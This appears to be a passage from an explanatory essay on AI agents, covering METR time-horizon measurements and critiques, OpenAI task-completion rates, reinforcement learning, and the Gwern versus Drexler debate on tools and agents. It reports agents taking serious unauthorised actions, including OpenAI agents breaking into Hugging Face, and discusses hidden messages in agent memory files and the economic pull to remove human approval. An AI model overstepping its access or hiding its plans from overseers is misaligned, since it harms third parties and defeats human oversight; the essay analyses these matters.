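Developers give today's agents files for storing memories, so the agents don't need a secret code to remember things. Hidden messages would matter mainly if people relied on reading those files to learn what an agent was planning.

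### How language-model agents perform

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the evaluation organisation METR, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR times human experts on more than a hundred software tasks. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to be at least 16 hours.

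In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that a 50% success rate is a poor measure of reliability, that the horizon at 80% is much shorter, and that the tasks involve only software. He attributed much of the recent increase in horizons to the programs around the models, such as tools that run and check code.

When tasks are measured by how long they take humans, a tenfold increase in length doesn't always represent the same amount of progress for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

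In METR's newer assessment, published in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Their update included much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

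Agents also do less well on everyday work than on METR's software tasks. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam argues from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of tasks agents can handle in practice. The comparison is rough because OpenAI and METR used different tasks and criteria for success, but a horizon of a few hours is clearly shorter than one of 16 hours.

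Agents at leading laboratories also took serious unauthorised actions in 2026. In July, for example, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

### What the loop does not explain

Some of this comes from training rather than the loop. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train these models on tasks with many steps. The model works through a task, a program checks the result, and training strengthens the choices that led to success. A choice in the tenth pass can therefore become more likely because of what happened in the two-hundredth. Unlike training on a fixed collection of text, this selects outputs for their consequences within the task.

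According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check answers automatically. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and links the faster growth to the rising share of computing power that developers devote to reinforcement learning. It predicts that growth will slow once that share is large. The timing suggests that reinforcement learning contributed to the faster growth, but it can't isolate the effect because tools, outer code and the underlying models all improved over the same years.

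A more direct test would run a model inside the same outer code before and after reinforcement learning and compare its behaviour. If the model pursued its tasks by unauthorised means only after the training, the training would be the more likely cause. If it did so both before and after, the more likely cause would be the loop or the text the model learned from.

### Gwern's case for agents

In 2012 Karnofsky expected people to leave powerful AI in "tool mode". Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons they won't.

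Gwern's economic reason is that people slow a system down. Suppose an automated trader takes ten seconds over each decision, five for its own calculation and five for a person to approve the result. Even if the calculation became instantaneous, the system would be only twice as fast. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, so a competitor who removes the person gains a growing advantage. People may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, Gwern says, human mistakes increasingly decided the games.

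Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a laboratory wants to find a material's melting point, which is somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees. A system that picks each measurement can start at 500 and halve the range every time, which locates the melting point to within a degree after ten measurements. Measuring at random temperatures would take about a thousand measurements to do as well. His most striking example is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in human games and then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself.

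Gwern adds that an agent can always imitate a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has learned when not to act. The argument also leaves out the harm from mistakes an agent makes when it does act.

The argument from learning shows that choosing measurements is useful, but not that the system choosing them should also carry them out. Under Bengio's proposal for experiments, a tool could suggest the next temperature and a technician could set the oven. AlphaGo needed far too many games for anyone to approve each move, but it played them on a simulated board. Gwern also uses "action" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which part of its input to process, which has no effect on anyone outside the network. His economic argument is harder to answer because it applies directly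 to the person who approves what the system does.

### Drexler's case for services

The engineer Eric Drexler argued for the opposite outcome in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Gwern summarises his view as saying that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler's alternative to a single general agent is many services, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources. A city that wanted a bridge could get a design from one service, a structural test from another and a cost estimate from a third, and its officials would decide what to build.

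Services of this kind don't have to be pure functions. A design service could revise its draft 500 times in a loop and still be bounded, as long as the outer code ends the loop, returns the draft and doesn't start a larger project. The task and budget limit the system much more than the lack of state in any one component does.

Events in 2025 and 2026 support parts of both arguments. As Gwern predicted, developers turned predictors into agents, and customers wanted them. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at list prices. In a company survey, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the agents for three months. Reinforcement learning also seems to have improved the models, as Gwern's argument from learning implies.

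Most of this work nevertheless looks more like Drexler's services than like an independent agent with long-term projects. Researchers assign a task of a few hours, the agent returns a result, and people decide what to do with it. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently finished work can still need substantial correction. But a few general models do most of these tasks, whereas Drexler expected many specialised systems. The limits on the tasks also depend partly on how long agents can work without going wrong, and developers are trying to extend that time.

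Agents are not yet always cheaper than people for the same work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took about $2,500 of human work. The best agents gained 1 to 1.5%, and human work became the better buy at a budget of about $3,300 at most. The figures may be different for newer models. The test also compared agents with people's past work on the project, whereas Gwern and Drexler disagree about whether agents will beat people who use equally advanced tools.
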